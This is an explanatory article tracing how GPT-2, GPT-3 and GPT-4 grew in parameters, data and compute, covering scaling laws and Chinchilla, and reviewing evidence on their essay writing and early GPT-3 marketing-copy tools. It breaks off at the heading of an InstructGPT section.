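# From GPT-2 to GPT-4: which abilities came with more data and compute, and how far they could be predicted

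## What grew between GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are large language models, programs that generate text. The American company OpenAI introduced them in February 2019, in 2020 and in March 2023. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer"; a transformer is a type of neural network that dates from 2017. All three models work on roughly the same principle. The obvious difference between them is the scale of training. Each time, OpenAI built a bigger network, trained it on more text and used far more computation.

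The models' abilities also changed a great deal. In its better attempts, GPT-2 could stay coherent for about a page, but OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists passages about fires burning under water among its failures. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed GPT-4 around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Researchers have argued ever since about how much of that difference scale explains and whether anyone could have predicted it.

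### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over the other tokens. To produce a passage, software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

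Training applies the same procedure to text that people have written. The software compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the numbers inside the network to make that token a little more probable. Because nobody has to label the text, the method can use almost anything written on the internet.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the GPT-2 paper, suggests that predicting text can teach a model more than fluency because ordinary text is full of demonstrations of tasks. GPT-2's training data included news stories that quote a remark in French and then give it in English, and predicting the English half well takes some ability to translate. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn such tasks because doing so improves its predictions. GPT-2 could answer questions, summarize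 and translate a little, though far less well than specialized systems of the time.

### Parameters, text and compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a transformer, nearly all of them sit in large grids arranged in layers, so the total follows from the network's dimensions. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it as about 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. GPT-2 had 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which gives 1.47 billion parameters. The GPT-2 paper reports 1.542 billion, and OpenAI later counted 1.558 billion. Most of the difference from the estimate comes from the table that converts tokens into numbers. GPT-3 had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 174 billion, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown,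 Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports 175 billion.

Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the training text changed in kind as well as size. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues collected pages linked from the forum site Reddit, keeping only links with at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. This gave them about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues needed much more, and took most of it from Common Crawl, a huge and messy archive of the web, which they filtered from 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes. They added books, English Wikipedia and an enlarged version of the Reddit-linked pages. The Reddit-linked pages made up under 4% of the available tokens but 22% of those used in training.

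Training compute is the total arithmetic in a training run, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. Kaplan and colleagues supply a convenient approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from two steps. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, so four more. For GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens:

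6 × 175,000,000,000 × 300,000,000,000 = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

A machine performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about ten years for that. *GPT-4 Predictions*, an essay written before GPT-4's release, gives nearly the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³, from the dataset of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs.

GPT-2's training compute is harder to estimate, because Radford and colleagues did not report how long they trained the model. They did report that each training step covered 512 sequences of text, and the model's context was 1,024 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used steps of the same size and usually ran 250,000 of them. If GPT-2 trained for that long, it processed about 131 billion tokens, repeating the same text many times, and used about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is only a guess at the order of magnitude.

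GPT-4's training compute cannot be calculated from the figures OpenAI published. In its technical report, OpenAI says it used publicly available and licensed data but withholds the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI estimates the compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the hardware and the length of the run, and marks the figure as low-precision. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for Epoch AI, puts the parameters at 1.8 trillion without showing a derivation. This parameter count cannot go straight into the formula above, because unconfirmed accounts describe GPT-4 as a "mixture of experts". In this design, each token passes through only part of the network, and only the parameters in use count towards compute.

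The table also gives context length, the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The figure for GPT-4 comes from OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-4*. OpenAI also sold a version with a context of about 32,000 tokens.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | Undisclosed; about 1.8 trillion according to Erdil |
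| Training text | 40 GB, about 8 million web documents | 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia | Undisclosed |
| Training compute | Undisclosed; perhaps 10²¹ FLOP, on the rough calculation above | About 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP | Undisclosed; about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to Epoch AI |
| Context length | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |

If these figures are about right, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was the bigger one, with parameters growing more than a hundredfold and compute perhaps 260-fold. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, parameters grew about tenfold and compute about 67-fold. GPT-4's scale has since become unremarkable. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated in December 2025 that a single site could repeat the run more than twenty times a month.

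### Loss and scaling laws

The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is its loss, where lower is better. The loss on a single token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token based on the preceding text, without the minus sign. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss on a test passage is the average over all its tokens.

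Papers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of English text, Radford and colleagues' four models had perplexities of 65.9, 47.3, 40.3 and 35.8, from the smallest (117 million parameters) to the full GPT-2. GPT-3 scored 20.5. Brown and colleagues dropped several similar tests because the test text was in their training data, but the Penn Treebank avoided this problem because it predates the modern internet.

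This kind of improvement is regular. Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss follows a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two are not limiting performance. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters, for example, multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whether the model was small or large. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, reduced the loss by about 11%. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide hardly mattered. Brown and colleagues then extended the compute trend by another factor of 100 with GPT-3 and saw only small deviations.

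Such a fitted formula is called a scaling law. The version OpenAI used for GPT-4 is

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant a sets the size of the part of the loss that compute can reduce, and the negative exponent b determines how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. The last term, c, is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is partly unpredictable and no model can predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. Kaplan and colleagues' compute fit had an exponent of −0.05 but no c, so using it here is only an illustration. With that exponent, the 67-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would multiply the reducible part of the loss by 0.81. That is a modest improvement for such a large increase in compute, but a dependable one, and OpenAI used the formula to predict GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models.

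A scaling law is a curve that fits the data, but there is no settled explanation of why it fits; *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the question as open. Extrapolating the curve therefore assumes that the pattern will continue. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. A fall in perplexity from 35.8 to 20.5 is a large improvement, but it does not show whether the model can now add three-digit numbers or write a working program.

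### How to divide the compute

Compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended the larger network. In their fits, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of data only as C^0.27. They also advised stopping training well before the loss levelled off. OpenAI followed this advice, and Brown and colleagues wrote that, based on this analysis, they had trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. Other developers did much the same, and by 2022 the largest model of this type had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

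In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues found that model size and the number of training tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold larger compute budget. They calculated that, for the same increase, the earlier advice meant a model 5.5 times larger with 1.8 times as many tokens.

They trained over 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways. The easiest to picture goes as follows. Fix a compute budget, train models of many sizes with exactly that budget, and plot the final loss against model size. The points form a valley. On one side the network is too small to make use of all the text it gets, and on the other it is so large that the budget runs out after too little text. The bottom of the valley marks the best size for that budget. Repeating this for nine budgets gave parameters growing as C^0.49 and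 tokens as C^0.51. The other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.46 and 0.54. The last pair came from fitting a formula with a separate term for each shortage:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E has the same role as c above, and A, B, α and β are constants to fit.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues partly to the training schedule. The adjustments to a model's parameters normally start large and shrink on a schedule over the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for all their models, so a measurement taken early in a run came from a model whose adjustments were still too large. This made short training runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length, and helped lead Kaplan and colleagues to favour model size. Many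 of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind also tested the new advice directly. They used the same compute as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text. This model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter model across a large range of tasks. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the data, disputed the original paper's confidence intervals, but Chinchilla's better results on these tasks do not depend on them.

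GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's compute could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By this standard GPT-3 was much too large for its training text, and some of a later model's gains over it could have come from dividing compute better between parameters and training tokens. It is unknown whether GPT-4 gained in this way, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it divided the compute.

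Most people quote a model's number of parameters, but compute is therefore a better measure of scale for models after 2022. Erdil describes how developers have since trained smaller models on even more text than Chinchilla's rule suggests, because smaller models cost less to run. He estimates that GPT-4o, the 2024 successor to GPT-4, has around 200 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of his figure for GPT-4, and warns that this estimate could be off by a factor of two.

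### Base models, post-training and prompts

GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 are base models, meaning that OpenAI trained them only to predict text. A base model continues whatever text it receives. If it receives a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper. Users need some skill to write a prompt whose most likely continuation is the output they want.

Post-training is any further training after that stage, usually to make the model follow instructions. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare the model's answers and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. OpenAI applied it to GPT-4 before release. GPT-3 in 2020 was trained only to predict text, so part of the difference people noticed between it and GPT-4 in 2023 came from post-training rather than scale.

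In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples into the input, followed by a new problem, and the model continues the pattern without any further training. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's context, and compared this with one example (one-shot) and with none (zero-shot).

The way a test is run and scored can affect the result as much as the model does. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 52.7% right, and 63.2% once Radford and colleagues filtered out common words that could not plausibly end a sentence. GPT-3 got 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is 13 percentage points if GPT-2's filtered score is compared with GPT-3's score without examples, and 34 if GPT-2's unfiltered score is compared with GPT-3's score with several. Larger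 models also make better use of examples. The few-shot format that helped GPT-3 on LAMBADA hurt the smallest model in its family.

### The models in between

Several other OpenAI models fill the gaps between the three generations, and much of the evidence about scale comes from them.

- The smaller GPT-3 models: Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Because the amount of text stayed the same, they come closest to isolating the effect of size.
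- Codex (2021): GPT models that OpenAI trained further on computer code.
- InstructGPT (2022): versions of GPT-3 with post-training on human ratings, so that they follow instructions.
- GPT-3.5 (2022): the family behind the first version of ChatGPT, and the usual point of comparison in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. OpenAI did not publish its size.

The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the list. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its schedule of model retirements, puts code-davinci-002 under Codex in one place and among the base GPT models in another.

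### Which of the models still run

In November 2019 OpenAI published the code and trained parameters of the full GPT-2, so anyone can still download and test it. OpenAI kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 on its own servers and sold access through an API, which lets other people's software send text to the model and receive text back. Once OpenAI switches off one of these models, independent testing of it largely ends.

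That has now happened to almost all of them. OpenAI's schedule gives shutdown dates of January 4, 2024 for the original GPT-3 base models and the InstructGPT models, March 26, 2026 for the earliest version of GPT-4, and October 23, 2026 for the remaining standard version of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Batista (2026) reported the October shutdown four days later in *Fim de uma era*, an article in the Brazilian BIT magazine. Consistent with this, a later OpenAI list, with notices up to November 10, no longer includes GPT-4 among the models awaiting retirement. According to that list, some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access to a model after its shutdown date.

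Researchers can still check a published GPT-2 score by rerunning the test. For GPT-3 and GPT-4, they usually have to rely on scores recorded at the time, which reflect whatever model version, prompt and scoring rule the tester used.

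## Essays: from drifting paragraphs to passing college coursework

Readers can tell a page by GPT-2 from a page by GPT-4 within a few sentences, but the difference is harder to measure. An essay has no answer key, so its score depends on who reads it and what they look for. There appears to be no study in which the same people marked essays by GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 on the same questions. The evidence consists of samples, one careful experiment with news articles, a Harvard student's informal test and a handful of exam scores.

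### GPT-2 and the unicorns

GPT-2's best-known piece of writing is a news story in OpenAI's announcement of the model. The researchers supplied two sentences about scientists discovering a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes, and GPT-2 wrote the rest. The story follows the form of a news report, naming a biologist and his university and reporting his remarks, but its details are inconsistent. GPT-2 named the species after its distinctive horn, then in the next sentence gave the animals four horns. Later, the explorers see the herd from the air but are also close enough to touch it.

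OpenAI needed ten tries to get this story. It chose all the samples in the announcement by hand, and estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. GPT-2 could do poorly on technical or obscure subjects.

GPT-2 had the same trouble with a school essay. Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, a blog post from the week after the announcement, reprints its answer to a homework question about the causes of the American Civil War. The essay first calls the cause easy to identify, and soon reports broad agreement that it was "a war of slavery on behalf of capitalism, about a century of slavery". The next sentence starts "But that's not what most people think of". Each sentence is more or less grammatical and related to the one before, but together they don't support any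 one position.

For *Growing Up Overnight* (June 2023), the magazine Asterisk gave several generations of model the same four openings and printed the results. The full-sized GPT-2 continues "It was the best of times" with a memoir of college in San Francisco, which breaks down at "making it difficult for me me me". Asked how AI will change the world, it writes several vague sentences about companies and data and finishes with "These companies are: Netflix." Its answer on the world's biggest problem begins as a personal opinion and turns into a quotation from a doctor, who complains that there are too many doctors and then that people are not getting treatment early enough.

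These passages are all under a hundred words, and GPT-2 could take in 1,024 tokens at once. The earlier sentences were therefore still in its input when the text began to drift, but the model made poor use of them.

The later model in the comparison, a version of GPT-3.5, stays on topic. Its answer about the world's biggest problem names poverty, lists causes and remedies, and ends with the need to understand root causes. The answer is orderly and rather dull ("Poverty has been around since ancient times"). When given the Dickens opening, the model reproduces much of the first paragraph of *A Tale of Two Cities* and then comments on it, so the prompt shows impressive recall but is a poor test of writing.

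Asterisk printed one GPT-2 passage for each opening, did not explain how it picked them, and included nothing by GPT-4. Unlike GPT-2, the GPT-3.5 version had also been post-trained to follow instructions, so some of the contrast comes from post-training, but these samples cannot show how much.

### Could readers spot GPT-3's news articles?

When Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3, they ran a cleaner test of the effect of model size. They asked people to distinguish model-written text from human-written text, reasoning that a model trained to imitate human text is doing well if people cannot tell the two apart.

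The researchers gave each model the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site Newser and had it write an article for each. Given only the first sentence of a news story, GPT-3 often treated it as a tweet and wrote replies, so they put three real news articles into the input as examples. Each model wrote five versions of every article. Without anyone choosing by quality, a program kept the version closest in length to the original, which was about 200 words.

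Around 80 Americans, recruited online, then took a quiz for each model. Between 57 and 73 per model remained after the researchers excluded people who failed a check question. Each participant read 25 articles, about half written by humans and half by a machine, and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". Accuracy was the share of correct judgements, excluding "I don't know" answers. Guessing would give 50%. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers gave one group articles from a small model they had made bad on purpose.

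| Model | Parameters | Readers' accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 160 million | 86% | 83–90% |
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 76% | 72–80% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3 Large | 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
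| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% |

Readers get worse at telling model-written articles from human-written ones as the models grow, and for the full GPT-3 their accuracy is indistinguishable from guessing. They spent more time per article on the larger models, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the drop. All eight GPT-3 models trained on the same amount of text and had no post-training, so this is fairly direct evidence that a bigger model alone writes more convincing short prose.

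The decline is uneven, though. Readers were more accurate with the 760-million-parameter model than with a model half its size, and their accuracy barely changed between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The 1.3-billion-parameter model is close to GPT-2 in size, and readers were right about its articles only 62% of the time. Much of the improvement that an ordinary reader could detect in a 200-word news item had therefore happened by roughly GPT-2's size, at least for models trained on GPT-3's text and given three examples to imitate.

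In a second test, the researchers had GPT-3 write longer articles, of about 500 words, based on 12 Reuters world news stories. Readers' accuracy in telling generated articles from real ones was again 52%, compared with 88% for articles by the bad control model.

The GPT-3 article that fooled the most people reports that the United Methodist Church has agreed to split over gay marriage. Only 12% of judgements about it were correct. It describes an earlier split in 1968, when a tenth of the members supposedly left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church, but that was the year that church and the Methodists merged. Participants were told not to look anything up, so the experiment tested whether the prose sounded right, not whether the history was true. Only 61% of judgements were correct even for the easiest article to spot, a confused item about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and a tuxedo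 in which a speaker repeats "You can change your mind" three times.

A news item also needs little structure, because its facts can go in almost any order, while an essay's conclusion has to follow from what came before. Brown and colleagues noted that GPT-3 still repeated itself over the length of a document, contradicted itself, and lost coherence in long enough passages.

### The "sixth-grade essay"

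People often compare the three generations to school grades, and they sometimes describe GPT-3's writing as a sixth-grade essay (age 11 or 12). That phrase could mean two different things.

One is readability. The usual measure in the United States is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which needs only three counts:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Longer sentences and longer words raise the grade, regardless of content. GPT-2's sentence "These companies are: Netflix." has four words and seven syllables, which gives 1.56 + 20.65 − 15.59, or about 6.6, a sixth-grade level. The formula is meant for longer passages, but a longer passage of nonsense would also get a respectable grade. The grade estimates how much schooling a reader needs, and many good writers aim for a low one.

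The other possible meaning is a mark on a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. A teacher using a sixth-grade rubric decides whether an essay meets that year's expectations for, say, organization, evidence and grammar. This is much closer to what people mean by the phrase, but somebody has to mark the essays.

For GPT-3, nobody seems to have done so in a way that would support the label, and the phrase has no clear origin. The nearest early match is a remark in the magazine NOVAsia that GPT-2's Civil War essay could, at a glance, "pass for the work of a distracted middle school student". American middle school usually runs from sixth to eighth grade, so the description fits, but it was one writer's impression.

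*What Do Teachers Think About an AI Model That Writes Essays?* (Kwapo, 2022), an article in the American newspaper Education Week, comes closest to a teacher's verdict on GPT-3. Maya Kruger, a sixth-grade teacher in Minnesota, asked GPT-3 for an eighth-grade analysis of the novel *They Both Die at the End*, with quotations. The result was better than she had expected, but she thought it would not have earned a student an especially good score, and she objected that it did not cite its examples properly. More seriously, the essay quotes a passage in which the parents of Rufus, one of the two heroes, refuse money to end his life early, but in the novel Rufus is an orphan. Lauralyn Taylor, a high school teacher in Detroit, asked for a personal essay about adversity and got a generic story about childhood cancer, which she thought lacked "the depth, the voice, and the authenticity" of a real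 one.

Neither teacher gave a grade. They used a free trial account that limited the length of the output. By 2022 OpenAI was also offering versions of GPT-3 with post-training, so it is unclear which kind of model they were judging. The same month, a reporter for Education Week (2022) requested an essay on the Webb telescope for a fifth-grade science class and got a seven-sentence paragraph that she called elementary-level. Her estimate was lower than the teachers', but a simple essay was appropriate for the grade she had specified.

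In early 2023, before GPT-4 came out, Michael Horn and Daniel Curtis had the next model, ChatGPT, write 27 essays, three for each grade from fourth to twelfth, and paid a grading service to mark them on Tennessee's official rubrics. Education Next's *To Teach Better Writing, Don’t Ban Artificial Intelligence. Instead, Embrace it* reports that the essays passed at every grade level. A sixth-grade guide to buying sustainable fish scored 94%, losing points only for the development of its ideas. An eighth-grade piece in the voice of Puck from *A Midsummer Night's Dream* scored 69%, partly because it got the plot wrong. In the upper grades, ChatGPT performed like a B or C student. Its lowest mark was a D+, which it received five times, always on questions about a long work of literature.

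GPT-3.5 wrote the graded sixth-grade essay when asked for "a sixth-grade writing level", and the same model could pass as a twelfth-grader. Describing GPT-3's writing as sixth-grade is a guess. It may be fair for some outputs, but GPT-3's writing varied too much with the prompt for a single school grade to describe it well.

### GPT-4 at Harvard

In the summer of 2023 Maya Bodnick, who had just finished her first year at Harvard, tested whether GPT-4 could have passed that year. She gave it essay assignments from her own courses and asked the instructors to grade the results. Her account, Slow Boring's *ChatGPT goes to Harvard*, covers seven essays, each for a different course. The shortest assignment asked for a creative explanation of an economic idea in 300 to 500 words. The longest asked for seven to nine pages about a conflict in the student's own life, and GPT-4 wrote about an invented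 roommate who used AI to cheat on his assignments.

Bodnick submitted GPT-4's text unedited, except that she joined several responses together because the model would only write about 750 words at a time. She told the graders that each essay might be by her or by the AI, though GPT-4 had written all of them. In an interview with the Boston broadcaster GBH, she said she had told them that half were hers. She also asked the graders to ignore the lack of citations. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI Anxiety*, they knew it was an experiment and marked the papers after the semester had ended.

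The essays for The American Presidency and Conflict Resolution got As, and the two economics essays got an A and an A−. The Spanish essay got a B and the Latin American Politics essay a B−. The other grade was a Pass.

Two averages circulate because Slow Boring corrected the article after publication. The original version had eight grades, including a C in Expository Writing, Harvard's compulsory first-year writing course. The editor removed the C after learning that the person who supplied the assignment and grade was a graduate student in the English department who did not teach the course. On the usual American scale, an A is worth 4 points, an A− 3.7, a B 3, a B− 2.7 and a C 2, and a Pass does not count. The seven grades that counted originally total 23.4 points, an average of 3.34, and removing the C raises the average to 3.57 (21.4 points over six grades). The GBH interview predates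 the correction and gives the older figures of eight graders and an average of 3.3.

The correction was reasonable, but it removed the only essay for a course about writing, which also had the worst grade. With so few essays, removing it changes the average by almost a quarter of a point.

Several graders praised the prose, and one called it "beautifully written", though the Conflict Resolution grader thought the paper overdid the "adjectives and metaphors". The lower grades came from weak arguments. The Spanish instructor found "no analysis". Steven Levitsky, who taught Latin American Politics, wrote that the paper "completely fails to take economic factors into account", ignored the main arguments on the other side and used Venezuela as an example that did not fit.

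The experiment is a weak measurement because each essay had only one grader, who had been told that it might be machine-written, and there were no student essays for comparison. Bodnick acknowledges that Harvard grades generously, and told GBH that the uncorrected average of 3.3 was lower than a typical Harvard student's. The results are still good evidence that in 2023 GPT-4 could write essays of several pages that would pass in a range of first-year courses, with almost no work from the student. No recorded result for GPT-2 or the original GPT-3 comes close to this.

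### The exams where GPT-4 did not improve

OpenAI's own results seem to contradict this. Its report on GPT-4 includes two Advanced Placement (AP) exams in English, which American high school students take for college credit, and the writing section of the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. GPT-4 scored the same as GPT-3.5 on all three, though it did better on most of the other exams in the report.

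| Exam | Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Language | 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 |
| AP English Literature | 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GRE Writing | 0 to 6 | 4 | 4 |

Colleges that give credit for AP exams generally require a score of at least 3. OpenAI placed GPT-4 between the 8th and 22nd percentiles of test takers in AP English Literature, and around the 54th in GRE Writing. It seems odd that a model could fall short of college credit in English and still earn As at Harvard.

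Part of the puzzle arises because the tests compared different things. Bodnick submitted no essays by GPT-3.5, so her grades show how well GPT-4 wrote but not how much it had improved on GPT-3.5. She had the impression that accuracy had improved enormously, but she did not test it. The exams do compare the two models, and they show no gain. Both results would make sense if GPT-3.5 could already write a passable college essay, and its marks from Horn and Curtis's graders suggest that it nearly could.

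The tasks were also different. AP English is largely an exam in close reading. Students answer multiple-choice questions about unfamiliar passages and write three timed essays, most of which depend on texts printed in the exam. *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people writing with AI help, used the official rubric for the argument essay in AP English Language, which gives one point for a thesis, up to four for evidence and commentary, and one for sophistication. Clear, correct prose earns very little by itself. An essay with a neat thesis and thin support might get two or three of the six points. GPT-4 scored in about that range, earning 53% of the available essay points in Language and 39% in Literature. Levitsky and the Spanish instructor also complained of thin support in its Harvard essays, and ChatGPT got its D+ grades in literature too. Bodnick's graders had agreed to overlook citations,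 where a model's invented sources would have been easiest to catch.

The exam scores are also rough. An AP grade of 2 covers a wide range of performance, so GPT-4 could have written somewhat better essays than GPT-3.5 and still received the same grade. OpenAI had the models write each exam essay only once, and one or two hired graders marked it. A different attempt or grader could have changed the result by a point in either direction.

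The most likely explanation is that both models wrote fluent, well-organized general essays but were weak at building an argument from a specific text. The big change in prose came before GPT-4, between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-3.5 in 2022. That change is hard to attribute to scale, because OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's size and had also added post-training by then.

### How current models' essays score

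By 2026 AI essays were getting top marks, at least on school rubrics. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a test with a national exam for 12th-grade students. A language model wrote 20 essays of 400 words on freedom of speech and hate speech, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked them out of 27. Nineteen got full marks and one lost a point for spelling, for an average of 26.95. GPT-4.1 gave the students' essays an average of 18.2.

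Human graders had given the students lower marks, averaging 13.95 across 764 essays, and no student got full marks from both graders. But no human marked the machine's essays in this exercise. If GPT-4.1 scored them about four points too high, as it did the students' essays, human graders would have given them around 22 or 23, still far above the student average. It may have overscored prose like its own by more than that. The model that wrote the essays also had a summary of the marking criteria in its prompt, so it could write to the rubric.

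*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) did use human readers, who were three students of Korean language and literature. They scored 24 essays by four language models and six by school students on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' average was 18.35 points higher. Some of that lead came from mechanics, since all 72 ratings of machine essays gave full marks for spelling. The school students came first or tied for first on creativity and natural Korean phrasing, but the readers agreed least on those qualities, so this advantage is uncertain. Six student essays is also a very small sample, and the readers had helped to write the rubric after learning which earlier essays came from machines.

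Larger comparisons with blind marking are possible. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used graders with master's or doctoral degrees, assigned three or four of them to each essay, and did not tell them which experimental group the writer belonged to. A similar comparison between current models and students would be more conclusive than the two studies above.

An essay that scores well on a rubric can still fail with some readers. Machine-written essays are now common in university admissions and count against the applicant, according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). An applicant's essay has to distinguish one person from thousands of others, and correct spelling and a clear structure do not achieve that. In 2022, Taylor had found the same distinctiveness missing from GPT-3's story about cancer.

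## Marketing emails and other persuasive messages

A marketing email is easier to write than an essay. It may be only a hundred words long, it follows a familiar pattern, and it doesn't need an original argument. Writing one still takes four abilities. The writer has to produce fluent text, follow the company's brief on content and length, and use a tone that suits the company, since a bank and a surf shop write differently. The writer also has to avoid inventing discounts or delivery dates, because customers will expect the company to honour them.

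### Writing to a brief before instruction training

GPT-2 was partly fluent. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, described it in 2023 as "just starting to string together plausible-sounding paragraphs". It could also imitate a tone, as the unicorn story did with news reporting. But it often contradicted itself, and an email in which the price changes halfway through is useless. Nor was there a dependable way to give GPT-2 a brief. A marketer could write the opening lines and hope that the continuation stayed on the same sale. (This is an inference from GPT-2's stories and essays, not from a test on advertising.)

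GPT-3 was much more fluent but had the same trouble with plain instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example where the prompt was an instruction to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3, still a base model, continued with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang. OpenAI picked the example to advertise a newer model, so it does not show how often GPT-3 failed this way.

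Few-shot prompting got around much of the problem, because a few finished emails in the input show the model the length and tone the client wants. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) told developers that they could "program" the model with just a few examples. Examples probably do less to prevent invented facts. If all three sample emails offer a discount, the model may well put one in the fourth, even if the client isn't offering one.

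### The first copywriting products

Companies were building on GPT-3 within months of its release. OthersideAI, which three Syracuse University students founded in July 2020, made a tool that expanded a few bullet points into a complete email. Newsday reported that the company had raised $2.6 million, and Syracuse University Libraries' *OthersideAI Announces Funding of $2.6 million* calls the tool one of the first commercial products built entirely on GPT-3. GeekWire described "a flock of startups" trying to improve email with GPT-3 and other technology. In December 2020, Product Hunt's *The robots won* listed ten GPT-3 products, including Magic Email, which summarized and wrote emails in one click.

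Other firms concentrated on advertising. The founders of Copy.ai had early access to GPT-3 and used it to build small apps for their friends. In *Copy.ai announces Series A funding* (2021), they recall getting the idea for the company because writing the marketing copy took them more time than anything else. According to Literary Hub's *Copywriters beware! A copywriting AI has just raised nearly $3 million* (2021), a customer entered a subject and a type of copy, and the tool offered several versions. Digital Trends put the company's recurring revenue at $67,000 a month as of March 2021. That month OpenAI counted more than 300 applications using GPT-3, which together produced 4.5 billion words a day.

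Marketing Brew (2021), a marketing newsletter, tested Copy.ai by giving it the newsletter's name and a one-line description. The tool wrote a paragraph promising "provocative ideas, fresh thinking, provocative insights", which the newsletter described as pretty close. The paragraph has the right tone and follows the brief, but it repeats "provocative" and makes hardly any factual claims that could be wrong.

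Search Engine Land judged that GPT-3 was not ready to take over a marketer's copywriting, though it could provide inspiration. The sales figures are consistent with that judgment. They show that people would pay for drafts, but they don't measure whether the drafts sold anything. Customers picked the best of several versions, so the tool could be worth paying for even if most of its drafts were poor.

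### InstructGPT: training on human preferences

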